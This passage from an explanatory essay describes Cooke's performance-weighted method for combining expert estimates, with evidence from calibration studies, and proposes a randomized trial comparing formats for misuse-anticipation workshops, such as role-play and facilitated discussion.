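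An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight. The accuracy score has more influence because it can differ between experts by a factor of thousands or more, while the second score usually differs by a factor of about three. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

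In one study, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species had done to the Great Lakes of North America. They also answered 13 calibration questions, such as the weight of fish caught in 2006. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about one billionth. Weighting all nine equally gave a combined score of 0.044. Cooke's method gave weight to only two of them and raised the score to 0.93. The middle estimates of the damage were nearly the same under both methods, but equal weighting produced ranges that were on average 34% wider.

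This spread isn't unusual. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies with about 320 experts, of whom only 87 scored above 0.05. In about a fifth of the studies, no expert did. Reputation wouldn't have identified the high scorers, since a review of six other panels found that experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance.

Cooke's method of weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, according to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. That comparison favours Cooke's method because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to test them. A fairer check uses some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Hanea and colleagues cite a study in which performance weights did better than equal weights on this kind of test in 54 of 73 cases. In their own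 forecasting data, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

As a calibration question, the organisers of a misuse workshop might ask experts to estimate what share of the money lost to cloned-voice calls a bank recovered last quarter, before the bank publishes the figure. Such questions take effort to find, and a detective and a software engineer may need different ones. Good answers about this year's fraud also don't show that someone can predict an attack nobody has tried.

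The method is safer for estimating quantities than for finding new misuses. In 13 to 15 of the 33 studies, depending on the version of the method, it gave all the weight to a single expert. Relying on one expert may give the best available figure for annual losses, but a search for new misuses needs everyone's ideas, so organisers should collect those before weighting anyone's estimates.

### What a fair trial would compare

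Researchers could find out which kind of workshop works best by randomly assigning similar experts to different formats, with the same briefing and hours. The formats could include an ordinary meeting, private scoring with a facilitated discussion, and attacker role-play. Some people should also work alone and answer twice, to show how much the discussion adds. Each format would need many groups, because group members influence one another. RAND's comparison of twelve teams was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

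The researchers could then measure the three kinds of accuracy separately. To test how well groups find pathways, they could ask judges who don't know which format produced each idea to decide whether it is a sound pathway. If all the groups together found 60 sound pathways and the average role-play group found 24, the average role-play group would have found 40% of the known total, though nobody could count the pathways that every group missed. To test the rankings, the researchers would choose in advance which police or bank figures to compare them with. To test the probabilities, they could calculate Brier scores on questions that resolve within a year or two.

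The misuse workshops at Oxford and UCL and the violet-teaming pilot each used only one format, so their results can't show whether the same people would have found more with another. Researchers have compared methods for a related task, forecasting. From 2011, the American intelligence research agency IARPA held a tournament in which five university teams used different methods to predict hundreds of political, economic and military events. The Good Judgment Project won, and found that structured discussion improved its forecasts. But the teams differed in their participants as well as their methods, and they didn't have to think of new crimes.
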